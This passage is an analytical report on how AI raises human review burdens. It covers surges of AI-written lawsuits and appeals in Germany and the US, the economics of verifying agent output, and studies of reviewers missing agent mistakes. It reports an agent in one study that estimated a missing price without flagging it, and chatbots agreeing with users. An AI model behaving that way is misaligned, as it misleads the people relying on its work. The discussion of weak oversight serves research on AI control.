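The result depends on how many requests people review. If the insurer's staff still spent 15 minutes on every one, they would need 100 hours, and the total would rise to 133 hours. If a rule required people to review each refusal, the total would fall in between, depending on how many requests the software marked for refusal. Clinics may also appeal more refusals once AI can write the appeal. Even if both sides spend fewer hours, patients may wait for permission in 300 cases where they previously needed none.

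### Rules for AI systems

Governments have begun to write similar duties for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep technical documentation and to design the systems to log what they do automatically. These duties take effect in stages. Automatic logs are cheap to produce, which makes it easier for lawmakers to demand them. If companies had needed clerks to write down every step of every decision, they would surely have objected more strongly.

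Human oversight, which means people approving, monitoring, checking or correcting what an AI system does, is harder to make cheap. Article 14 of the Act requires that people who are able to notice and deal with problems oversee high-risk systems. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that such rules assume reviewers have enough time, however much an AI system produces. He writes the condition as

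V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. If a lender's AI system assesses 1,000 loan applications a day and each review takes three minutes, the lender needs 50 hours of review a day. When cheaper processing brings in 2,000 applications, it needs 100. A faster AI system won't reduce that time, because the lender spends all of it on people.

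A legal minimum review time would therefore change how automation affects jobs. A machine that works ten times as fast can let an office employ far fewer people if there is no such minimum. The three-minute minimum would limit each reviewer to 20 applications an hour however good the technology became, so once the machine did everything except the review, staff numbers would have to grow in step with volume.

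Naito also calculates that if the review load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. He therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review. The calculation is sound, but Naito assumes the growth rate for illustration, and it is unlikely to last indefinitely in most offices. He limits his argument to places where anyone can submit more work, such as patent offices and courts. He does not expect the same problem in a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, because it can match its staff to its patients.

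Article 14 does not necessarily require a person to read every output. One supervisor could monitor error rates and check a sample of decisions, perhaps looking more closely at unusual cases. If reviewers checked one loan application in ten, the lender with 2,000 a day would need 10 hours of review a day instead of 100. The actual figure will depend partly on what regulators and courts accept as adequate oversight. A company that fears blame for a bad decision may check more than the law requires, just as banks investigate millions of alerts that never become reports.

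Oversight also creates records. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations to define and document their oversight procedures. Reviewers may therefore have to note which decisions they checked, what errors they found and what happened next. AI can draft that record too, but if a company uses the record as evidence of human review, someone will need to confirm that the review took place.

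## AI-assisted lawsuits, claims and applications

A clinic that uses AI to appeal an insurer's refusal makes work for the insurer, and people who use AI to write lawsuits and benefit claims can now do the same to courts and government offices. Many people with a grievance used to file nothing because writing a claim took hours and some knowledge of the rules. AI removes much of that effort, but the court or office still has to decide every claim it receives.

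Even small savings in effort can lead people to make more requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) mentions that an app Boston introduced for requesting city services led to a 33 percent rise in reports. AI saves much more effort, because it can tell people what they are entitled to, explain the rules and write the letter.

Suppose a benefits office sends 1,000 people a month a decision they could appeal. Writing an appeal takes six hours, so only 100 of them appeal. With AI it takes half an hour, and 150 people appeal.

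| | Appeals | Claimants' hours | Office hours per appeal | Total office hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 600 | 2 | 200 |
| More appeals | 150 | 75 | 2 | 300 |
| More and longer appeals | 150 | 75 | 3 | 450 |

AI speeds up the claimants but leaves the office's output per hour unchanged, so g = 1 in the earlier rule, v ÷ g, and the office's hours rise in proportion to volume. If the appeals also get longer, g falls below 1. In the last row, the office's workload has more than doubled, even though claimants and officials together spend 525 hours instead of 800. Office statistics would show only the office's increase, because nobody records how long claimants spend on their letters.

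### Surges in requests to government

Schmitz and colleagues looked for such surges in 12 countries. For each country and each of 13 areas of government, they asked an AI model with web search to suggest services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. AI models then researched the candidates, and a person reviewed the results. They counted a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

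The researchers identified 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials named AI in 58 of them (69 percent), and in the other 26 only outside sources did. The researchers call the phenomenon "agentic flooding", but in 87 percent of cases AI contributed text that took little effort to produce, and people generally submitted it themselves.

Requests had become more numerous in 50 of the cases and longer or more complex in 76, with both changes in 42. A limit on the number of requests per person does not restrict their length. Some letters in German court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. Longer requests may be easier to notice, because an official can often recognize AI prose in a letter, while an online form filled in by an AI agent looks like any other.

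The method cannot show how much AI contributed, or whether it caused any particular surge. An official who sees more claims and knows that people use ChatGPT may connect the two without checking. Only 25 of the cases have annual figures, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 84 cases are also little evidence of how common surges are, because the researchers collected only positive cases and left out any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

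Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. Their argument makes it likely that AI caused some of the surges, though officials who read the same news about AI are not entirely independent. Most effects so far have been moderate, such as overworked staff and requests for larger budgets.

### Germany's social courts

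Germany's social courts are among the more serious examples. They hear disputes about benefits, such as whether somebody is entitled to a wheelchair or parental allowance. People can represent themselves and rarely have to pay anything. According to VdK (2026), a German welfare association, the number of new cases a year fell by about 182,000 between 2010 and 2024.

Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) cites a survey by a German judges' journal, which found that ordinary cases in the social courts increased by 10 percent in 2025 and urgent applications by 47 percent. Applications of 20 pages or more have become common. Roloff's *100 Jahre Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz* (2026) reports that labour courts are also receiving more cases, and bulkier ones.

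The increase continued in 2026, at least in disputes with job centres, which pay benefits to people looking for work. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) gives figures for January to July from two claimants' organizations and a lawyers' association. Compared with the same months of 2025, objections sent to job centres rose by 31 percent, lawsuits by 19 percent and urgent court applications by 125 percent.

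AI is not the only possible cause. One of the claimants' organizations says job centres have become much harsher. People who suddenly lose their income need a court order quickly, so harsher decisions could explain why urgent applications grew fastest. AI could also explain it, because an urgent court application is probably harder to write than an objection to a job centre.

Nobody has counted AI-written court filings. *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), a press report from the Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen, a German social court, explains that people seldom label them, so judges rely on experience. The court's judges believe AI helped write a considerable share of the filings in basic benefit cases, especially those from people without lawyers, but they see less of it in fields such as pensions. When members of the Bundestag asked whether AI-written filings were increasing in other kinds of courts,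 the German government said it had no concrete evidence of a current rise.

In August 2026, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that the surge could block the justice system (Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). The surge had not blocked the social court in Duisburg by the end of 2025. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to AI, but the court's backlog grew by only 4.4 percent that year, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Most of the jump came in the second half of the year, so some of the delay may have come later.

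### Americans who sue without a lawyer

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) uses American federal court records to analyse about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.33 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94 percent afterwards.

| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
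|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented plaintiffs | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Represented parties | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |
| All civil filings | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |

A few filings fit neither of the first two rows. Represented filings fell by about 1,000 a quarter, less than half the rise in self-represented filings, so people who dropped their lawyers probably account for only part of that rise. The rest would be lawsuits that nobody would have filed before.

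The 3 percent rise in all filings understates the recent increase because it is an average over nearly three years in which growth was accelerating. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that total civil filings in fiscal year 2025 were 14.4 percent above their average before AI, and that self-represented cases made up 59 percent of the growth. Courts also give these cases more attention than others, because judges have to screen them and read them charitably.

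Each case has also grown. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record every motion, response, order and hearing. In the first 180 days of a self-represented case, the average number rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, or by 38 percent. The total per court rose by 158 percent, so the number of cases must have grown by about 87 percent:

1.87 × 1.38 = 2.58

Cases with lawyers on both sides also produced 23 percent more docket entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Even so, self-represented cases took no longer to finish than in 2015–2019. Court staff may have worked longer hours or spent less time on each entry, but dockets do not record hours.

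### Was it AI or the economy?

The surge was largest in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work. The self-represented share rose by 7 percentage points in civil rights cases and hardly at all in intellectual property, according to Cohen-Sasson. AI could explain this pattern, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could too, since people who own patents can usually afford lawyers. It notes that self-represented filings rose by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, and that Americans have fallen further behind on their debts since 2021. It also attributes the surge to the federal government's retreat from consumer protection and civil rights enforcement in 2025, which left people to sue on their own.

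Debt explains less of the growth than this suggests, because people who fall behind on a credit card usually become defendants, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 39,167 cases in fiscal year 2025, about twice their earlier average, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Weaker enforcement may have contributed in 2025, but it cannot explain the rise in 2024.

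Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, who were probably overrepresented.

Cohen-Sasson built a more transparent measure and applied it to 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases brought under other federal laws. The measure ranks complaints on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flags complaints whose average rank is above roughly the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that the measure flagged. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form,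 the share left after this subtraction was 13.9 percent of those filed since ChatGPT's release. Stricter and looser thresholds gave between 10.3 and 15.4 percent.

Since ChatGPT's release, self-represented filings have averaged 6,423 a quarter. About 2,270 of these, or 35 percent, are above the earlier average. Even if every flagged plaintiff had sued only because of AI, most of the excess would need another explanation. But the measure probably misses a lot of AI use. It would not flag someone who asks a chatbot whether they have a case and then writes the complaint themselves, although AI may have caused the lawsuit.

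### More citations and more dismissals

The flagged complaints look more professional, with a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. Yet among cases with freely written complaints that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered.

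Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI is better at producing citations than at setting out the specific facts that federal judges look for. Easier writing may also lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could persuade people that a poor case is a good one.

Part of the gap may come from timing. AI use grew throughout the period, so flagged complaints are newer on average. A recent case that has already ended must have ended quickly, and courts can dismiss a case faster than they can try it. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending.

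Shah and Levy dealt with this problem by counting only outcomes within 180 days of filing, and only in cases filed early enough to have had the full 180 days. Among self-represented cases that ended in that time, dismissals rose only from about 60 to 63 percent, settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. They concluded that the quality of cases had hardly changed.

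The two findings are compatible. About 18 percent of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged, so a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points. Shah and Levy could easily have missed an effect that small. The people who use AI may already have had weaker cases, so neither study shows that AI makes a given complaint more likely to fail.

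### Submissions outside government

One of the earliest surges hit the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*. In February 2023 it received five times its usual number of submissions, which its editor attributed to AI, and it temporarily stopped accepting stories. Shah and Levy contrast the magazine with the federal courts, which cannot turn cases away wholesale or hire more judges without an act of Congress.

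Extra submissions can also achieve less at the magazine than at a benefits office. If a benefits office receives 50 more valid claims, 50 more people should get their money. A magazine has room for only so many stories, and an employer has only so many vacancies. If AI increases the applications for one job from 100 to 500, the employer has five times as many to read and still hires one person. The extra applications are useful only if they include someone better than the best of the original 100 and the employer finds that person.

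Schmitz and colleagues describe firms that file compensation claims against companies in bulk, for example over delayed flights, and keep a share of the money. These firms relied on templates long before AI, and some businesses now advertise AI for similar work. Smaller claims become worth pursuing for such firms when claims are easier to write.

### Valid claims that paperwork used to deter

An office may regard additional claims as a burden even when they are justified. In 2025, about a third of lawsuits against German job centres led to at least a partial correction, according to the figures in Sell. About half of the successful objections succeeded because of the authorities' errors or omissions. If nobody had objected, the offices would have had less work, but those mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

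The success rate can fall even as more people win. If 30 of the 100 appeals in the earlier example succeed, and 40 succeed once there are 150, the success rate falls from 30 to 27 percent, but ten more people receive money they were entitled to. In Saxony's social courts, claimants won at least partly in 24 percent of rulings on urgent applications in 2025, down from 26 percent in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. So there is little sign of a surge in hopeless applications, at least in this one German state.

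Settlements in self-represented American cases have also risen. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements a quarter before AI and more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025. Many may have been for small sums, and outright wins remain below 1 percent. Levy told MLex that it was unclear whether people were getting more justice in any substantive sense (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

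AI seems to bring in new plaintiffs. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 percent of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared there before, compared with 70 percent of unflagged ones. But there is no sign that the poorest have gained most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

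### Who loses under each response

In 56 percent of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made filing harder in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13. Most of these measures were small, each would burden different people, and nobody has measured how well they worked.

| Response | What it reduces | Who is likely to lose |
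|---|---|---|
| Fees | Claims for small sums | People with small valid claims or no spare cash |
| Limits per person | Repeated filings | People with several real disputes |
| Page limits | Length | People with complicated cases |
| Identity checks | Fake and duplicate filings | People without documents or digital skills |
| More staff | Waiting times | Taxpayers |
| AI at the receiving office | Staff time per filing | People whose unusual case the software misjudges |
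| Lower benefits or stricter eligibility | The reward for applying | Everyone who depends on the benefit |

In November 2026 Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to taz. Saxony's justice minister is considering such a fee after courts there received complaints of up to 300 pages, Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) reports. A flat fee might reduce the number of such complaints, but it would give people no reason to shorten them.

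A fee also filters claims by how much money is at stake, which is a poor guide to whether they are valid. Suppose writing a claim with AI takes €5 worth of someone's time, and people file when they expect to gain more than they spend. Someone with a 90 percent chance of winning €40 expects €36, so they file if filing is free but not if there is a €50 fee. Someone with a 5 percent chance of winning €3,000 expects €150 and files either way, even though their claim is much weaker. Refunding the fee to people who win would make the first claim worth filing, but only for someone who can spare €50 until it is decided.

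The surge happened even though filing a federal lawsuit in the United States costs $405. Judging by fee waiver rates, the number of self-represented plaintiffs who paid the fee rose from about 2,400 to 4,100 a quarter. The surge might have been even larger if filing were free, but this increase suggests that only a high fee would hold back lawsuits over large sums, and people on basic benefits could not pay such a fee.

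Limits on filings per person work against a few people who file hundreds of claims, but much less well against thousands who each file one. A large share of the flagged complaints came from first-time plaintiffs, which suggests that such limits would miss most AI-assisted lawsuits. Identity checks make limits easier to enforce and stop people from filing under invented names, but they can't stop people from filing weak cases under their own names.

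Hiring more staff avoids turning anyone away, but it is slow and expensive. Federal judges are especially hard to add, and Congress last expanded their number substantially in 1990. AI could save time in courts too, but current guidance bars federal judges from using it to draft opinions. Agencies have more freedom to use AI for sorting and summarizing, although many countries' laws restrict automated decisions.

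Some judges want to change how people file. The president of North Rhine-Westphalia's highest social court has asked claimants for simple applications and more dialogue, according to n-tv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026). NRV (2026), an association of German judges, proposes an online service to help people file, because courts must carefully examine even AI-written submissions that contain invented material. Sherman reports similar suggestions from American federal judges in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*.

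If such a service asked only for the facts the office needs, it could reduce the office's time per claim without discouraging anyone. In the earlier example, cutting the time per appeal to 80 minutes would let the office handle 150 appeals in its original 200 hours. But large redesigns can take years, while an office that already collects payments can raise a fee quickly. Schmitz and colleagues therefore think governments may well turn to restrictions first.

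## How much human checking AI agents create

A benefits office that gives its extra claims to AI agents still has to decide how many of their decisions a person should check. The first business computers needed keypunch operators to type in the data, while agents need people to look over the results. The time this takes depends on how much the agents produce, how much of it people review and how long each review takes:

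human hours = volume × share reviewed by people × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a clerk spends 24 minutes on each file and handles 20 files in an eight-hour day. Then an agent starts preparing the files, and the clerk only reviews them, which takes four minutes per file.

| Files a day | Share the clerk reviews | Clerk's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20, prepared by hand | – | 480 |
| 20 | 100% | 80 |
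| 120 | 100% | 480 |
| 200 | 100% | 800 |
| 200 | 60% | 480 |
| 200 | 10% | 80 |

At first the agent saves five sixths of the clerk's time. But if cheaper processing brings in more files, the saving is gone at 120 files a day, and at 200 the office needs a second clerk. Under the earlier rule, v ÷ g, output per hour has risen sixfold, so hours grow once volume rises more than sixfold. A faster agent would not help, as with the lender that had to review every loan application.

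With corrections, the saving disappears at a lower number of files. If the clerk finds a mistake in one file out of ten and redoes the whole file by hand, the average file takes 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6.4 minutes, and the saving is gone at 75 files a day.

An office that doesn't want to hire more clerks can let some files through unread. With 200 files a day, one clerk has time to read 60 percent of them. Several papers from 2026 propose explanations for this checked share, the fraction of AI output that people or machines review before it takes effect.

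### Why the checked share may fall

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for it:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G)

Here m is the part of the checking that machines can do, V is the human time available (Naito used V for volume), κ is the human time each item needs, and G is the number of items. If the formula gives more than 1, everything gets checked. Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If volume doubles, people have time for only a quarter of their part, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 1 whatever the volume.

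The formula may understate the benefit of machine checking, because it holds κ fixed as m rises. If software took over half the checking and cut the clerk's review from four minutes per file to two, the clerk could review all 200 files in 400 minutes.

It also assumes that human capacity can't grow quickly, which was not true in the one case where Gan could measure both submissions and reviews. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes all its submissions and reviews. Between 2019 and 2026, submissions rose from 1,565 to 19,474, and reviews rose even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper has received about four reviews since 2021. The conference managed this partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author who was registered to review. Few offices can require the people who submit work to help check it. A benefits office, for example, can't ask claimants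 to decide each other's claims.

The number of reviews also overstates how much human checking took place. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the 2026 reviews in full. Without those, each paper received about three reviews instead of four. The average review has shrunk from 507 words in 2022 to 439, and reviewers report slightly less confidence than in 2019. Most of the drop in confidence had happened by 2023, too early for AI-written papers to have caused it.

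A firm that could afford more reviewers may still choose not to hire them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power grows. The cost of verification is

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to come to light, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. Experienced people can often judge how something will turn out without waiting, although they also charge more.

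As computing gets cheaper, agents become worth using for more tasks, including many that are too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will use agents for these tasks anyway, because much of the damage from mistakes falls on other people. Suppose checking a file costs $2, and one file in 50 contains a mistake that costs the firm $50 and the customer $400. A reviewer who caught every mistake would prevent $9 of damage per file on average, so checking is worth the $2. But only $1 of that damage would fall on the firm, so the firm saves money by not checking. If it had to compensate its customers, it would check every file.

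Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to become more expensive, because agents will take over the routine tasks on which beginners learn. In the simplest version of their model, experience eventually becomes proportional to hours of practice, so halving practice halves experience and doubles the cost of verification if wages stay the same. Simulated exercises could replace some of the lost practice. Gan predicts a similar loss of skilled reviewers, but only after the affected beginners would have become senior. Neither paper has the data to test this.

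The argument holds only if checking agents' work continues to take human time. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools can make checking easier, but they assume that agents will improve faster than the tools. They don't estimate how fast either is improving.

### Workers who choose not to check

Employers may want every file checked, but the worker decides how carefully to check it. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. Checking takes effort and finds only some mistakes, and a worker who finds one has to redo the task.

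Their main result is that workers should switch abruptly between these options. If one task is worth delegating, so is every task like it. A slight difference in how well two people can spot mistakes may therefore lead one to do everything by hand and the other to delegate everything.

Delegating to AI without checking its work can hurt the employer even when nobody is careless or mistaken about the AI. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker gets a task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. A success is worth 14 points more than a failure to the worker, and 26 points more to the employer. Suppose the effort of doing the task costs the worker two points, and this worker is too poor at finding AI mistakes for checking to be worthwhile. The worker delegates, because the AI's lower success rate loses the worker 1.4 points but the saved effort is worth two. The employer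 loses 2.6 points and gets back only 0.6, because it bears 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort.

A more accurate AI can hurt the employer. If the AI got only 55 percent of tasks right, delegating would leave the worker 2.8 points worse off, so the worker would do the task by hand and the employer would lose nothing. At 65 percent, the worker delegates and the employer loses. With these numbers, the employer gains only when the AI's accuracy is within about two percentage points of the worker's.

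People who are good at finding mistakes can delegate tasks to AI and still deliver good work, so AI makes them more valuable, even if they were slow at doing those tasks themselves.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without seeing an AI's answers. With AI, the clinician needed about a third less time per case. In the model, checking took over 90 percent of the remaining time but caught only about 9 percent of the AI's mistakes. Out of 38 cases, the clinician got 15 completely right with AI and 17 without it. This difference could easily be chance, and the split between checking and other work was estimated from the model rather than timed directly.

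### Time spent supervising AI

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of freelancers and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3 percent less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for only two of the agents, at $0.94 and $2.39 per task.

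The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their sessions involved AI. Those who used it for a single step, such as finding ideas for a design, worked 24.3 percent faster than people without AI. Those who let it do the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to review and debug its output. At these rates, a task that takes an hour by hand would take an agent about seven minutes, but a person who had AI do the whole task would need about 70 minutes.

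The slowdown is weak evidence because it comes from very few people. About 12 of the 48 sessions involved AI, and somebody handed over the whole task in only about three of those. These freelancers may also have known less about the work. The agents were 2025 models, which succeeded far less often than people and sometimes made up figures when they couldn't read a document. Better agents would leave fewer mistakes to fix, which would bring the clerk's average file from 6.4 minutes back towards four. The average would fall below four only if the clerk also spent less time looking over each file.

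People can also help an agent during a task instead of reviewing its work at the end. In one data analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for the right files. After a person found them, the agent completed the analysis 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) has a much larger sample of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week supervising it. If the 11-hour estimate did not already subtract supervision time, the net saving was about 4.6 hours.

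The 6.4 hours also include giving AI background information and switching between tools, so checking alone must take less time. Glean sells workplace AI meant to provide this background information, so a large figure helps its marketing. Workers are also poor judges of how much time software saves them, as the study of tax auditors found.

In the same survey, however, 69 percent of AI users admitted to passing on AI work that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not stand behind. If they had checked all of it properly, they would have spent more time supervising. Surveys like this measure how much checking people do, which may be far less than their employers assume.

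### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Review is useful only if reviewers find the mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used a web-browsing agent that displays a record of its steps.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one, and only three people noticed. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

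The second study compared shorter summaries of what the agent had done. People recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Many people said they approved a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did badly, since it shows the approach without the details where the mistakes were.

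For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. They compared it with the original display on a set of answers, half of which were wrong. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1 percent) with the new display and 35 (72.9 percent) with the old one. The published averages imply that they recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small improvement came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

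With the new display, people recognized wrong answers about 40 seconds faster. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they approved, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Each judgment took nearly four minutes, about as long as the clerk's reviews, and people still missed almost half of the wrong answers.

The study was small, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard to verify. A clerk who sees similar files every day would probably do better. But the participants knew they were there to find mistakes, and several said they would make less effort in everyday life.

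### When review becomes a formality

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified what she called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over most of a job, people have to monitor it and step in when it fails. But they no longer practise the work, so they gradually lose the skill and the awareness of the situation they need to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that her point also applies to AI agents.

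An agent may ask for permission many times during a task, and people who have approved dozens of harmless requests stop reading them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes the tests. People who see an AI's answer before forming an opinion are more likely to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and help them keep their skills. These measures take time. A clerk who prepared three files a day by hand to stay in practice would spend 72 minutes on them, almost as long as it takes to review 20.

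Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position, and much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from chatbots. Nobody knows how quickly a clerk who only reviews files would lose the ability to judge them.

Bainbridge's problem can arise even when reviewers have plenty of time, and when volume exceeds their capacity, they also have to hurry. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid, even though their greater experience should have improved their decisions.

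Suppose 5 percent of the agent's files contain a mistake, and a four-minute review finds 80 percent of those. Huang and colleagues suggest that the share of mistakes a reviewer finds is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the reviewer's skill, so that each additional minute finds fewer than the one before. If the clerk reviews every file within the same 480 minutes, the results are:

| Files a day | Minutes per file | Mistakes | Found | Missed | Found per 100 files |
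|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 20 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 1.9 |

Volume grows by a factor of 3.3 and the number of missed mistakes by a factor of ten. But according to the office's records, the clerk has reviewed every file and is finding mistakes in fewer and fewer of them, so managers could easily conclude that the agent is improving. By the last row, review has become nominal, meaning that somebody approves every file but the approval is little evidence that the file is right.

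Scientific publishing may already have this problem. Naito cites a finding that about one in 20 papers that passed review at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Where the law requires human oversight, a reviewer may also take the blame for mistakes that nobody could have caught in the time available.

More accurate agents would help, but less than one might expect, because people check less carefully when mistakes are rare and so miss a larger share of them. And if the rate of mistakes halves while volume triples, the total number of mistakes still rises by half. Naito thinks the total is the right measure in fields where a single failure can do severe harm. For routine files, the rate seems a better measure, since halving it makes each customer half as likely to suffer a mistake.

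### Sampling and review by risk

The clerk could instead review 20 of the 200 files at random each day, which takes 80 minutes. Over 20 working days the clerk would review 400 files, enough to measure a 5 percent error rate to within about two percentage points. The precision would be almost the same if the office had processed 400,000 files that month instead of 4,000, so sampling can keep the hours of human checking constant however much volume grows.

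Checking a random sample of files lets the office estimate how often its agent makes mistakes, but it corrects few of them. If the agent makes ten mistakes a day and a clerk checks a tenth of the files, an average of nine mistakes will be in files that nobody read. The estimate will also be too low if the clerk overlooks mistakes in the sample, so it makes sense to spend more than four minutes on each sampled file. Sampling works well for mistakes that do little harm and can be corrected later, such as filing a letter under the wrong heading, but it is a poor safeguard for large payments.

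Offices can deal with this by matching review to risk. Suppose 30 of the 200 files involve large payments or refusals. If the clerk spends eight minutes on each of these and samples a tenth of the rest at four minutes each, the total is 308 minutes. The office processes ten times its original volume in less than two thirds of the time, and the riskiest files get twice the usual review time.

This saving depends on how well the office can tell which files are risky. A dangerous file that looks routine has only a one in ten chance of being read. If the office marks 100 files as risky instead of 30 to be safe, the clerk needs 840 minutes, more than an ordinary review of every file would take. Banks have the same problem with money-laundering alerts.

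Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend placing reviews before actions that have serious consequences and are hard to reverse. A reviewer who sees a payment after the agent has sent it can only record the mistake. They examined the controls described in 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Thirty-seven clearly described how the system recorded an agent's actions, but only six clearly showed at what point a person or a rule could stop the agent. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

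### Limits on what agents may do

Employers can also reduce the need for review by giving agents less authority. They might let an agent draft letters but not send them, or approve refunds only up to $50. Mistakes then do less harm, so more of the work can safely go unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues turn this idea into a limit on volume. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's work is wrong, 40 percent of it goes unchecked, and the firm is willing to accept ten mistakes a day in unchecked work. It can then let the agent process

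10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4) = 500 files a day

To process more, the firm has to check a larger share or get a more accurate agent. The calculation leaves out mistakes that reviewers overlook, so the safe limit is lower in practice.

Strict limits bring back some of the work that agents were supposed to remove. At 200 files a day, an agent that needs three approvals per file would interrupt the clerk 600 times, and the clerk would soon be approving requests without reading them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of several agents can fail. A limit that software enforces, such as the $50 ceiling on refunds, avoids this overload because the clerk sees only the requests above it.

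### Machine checking

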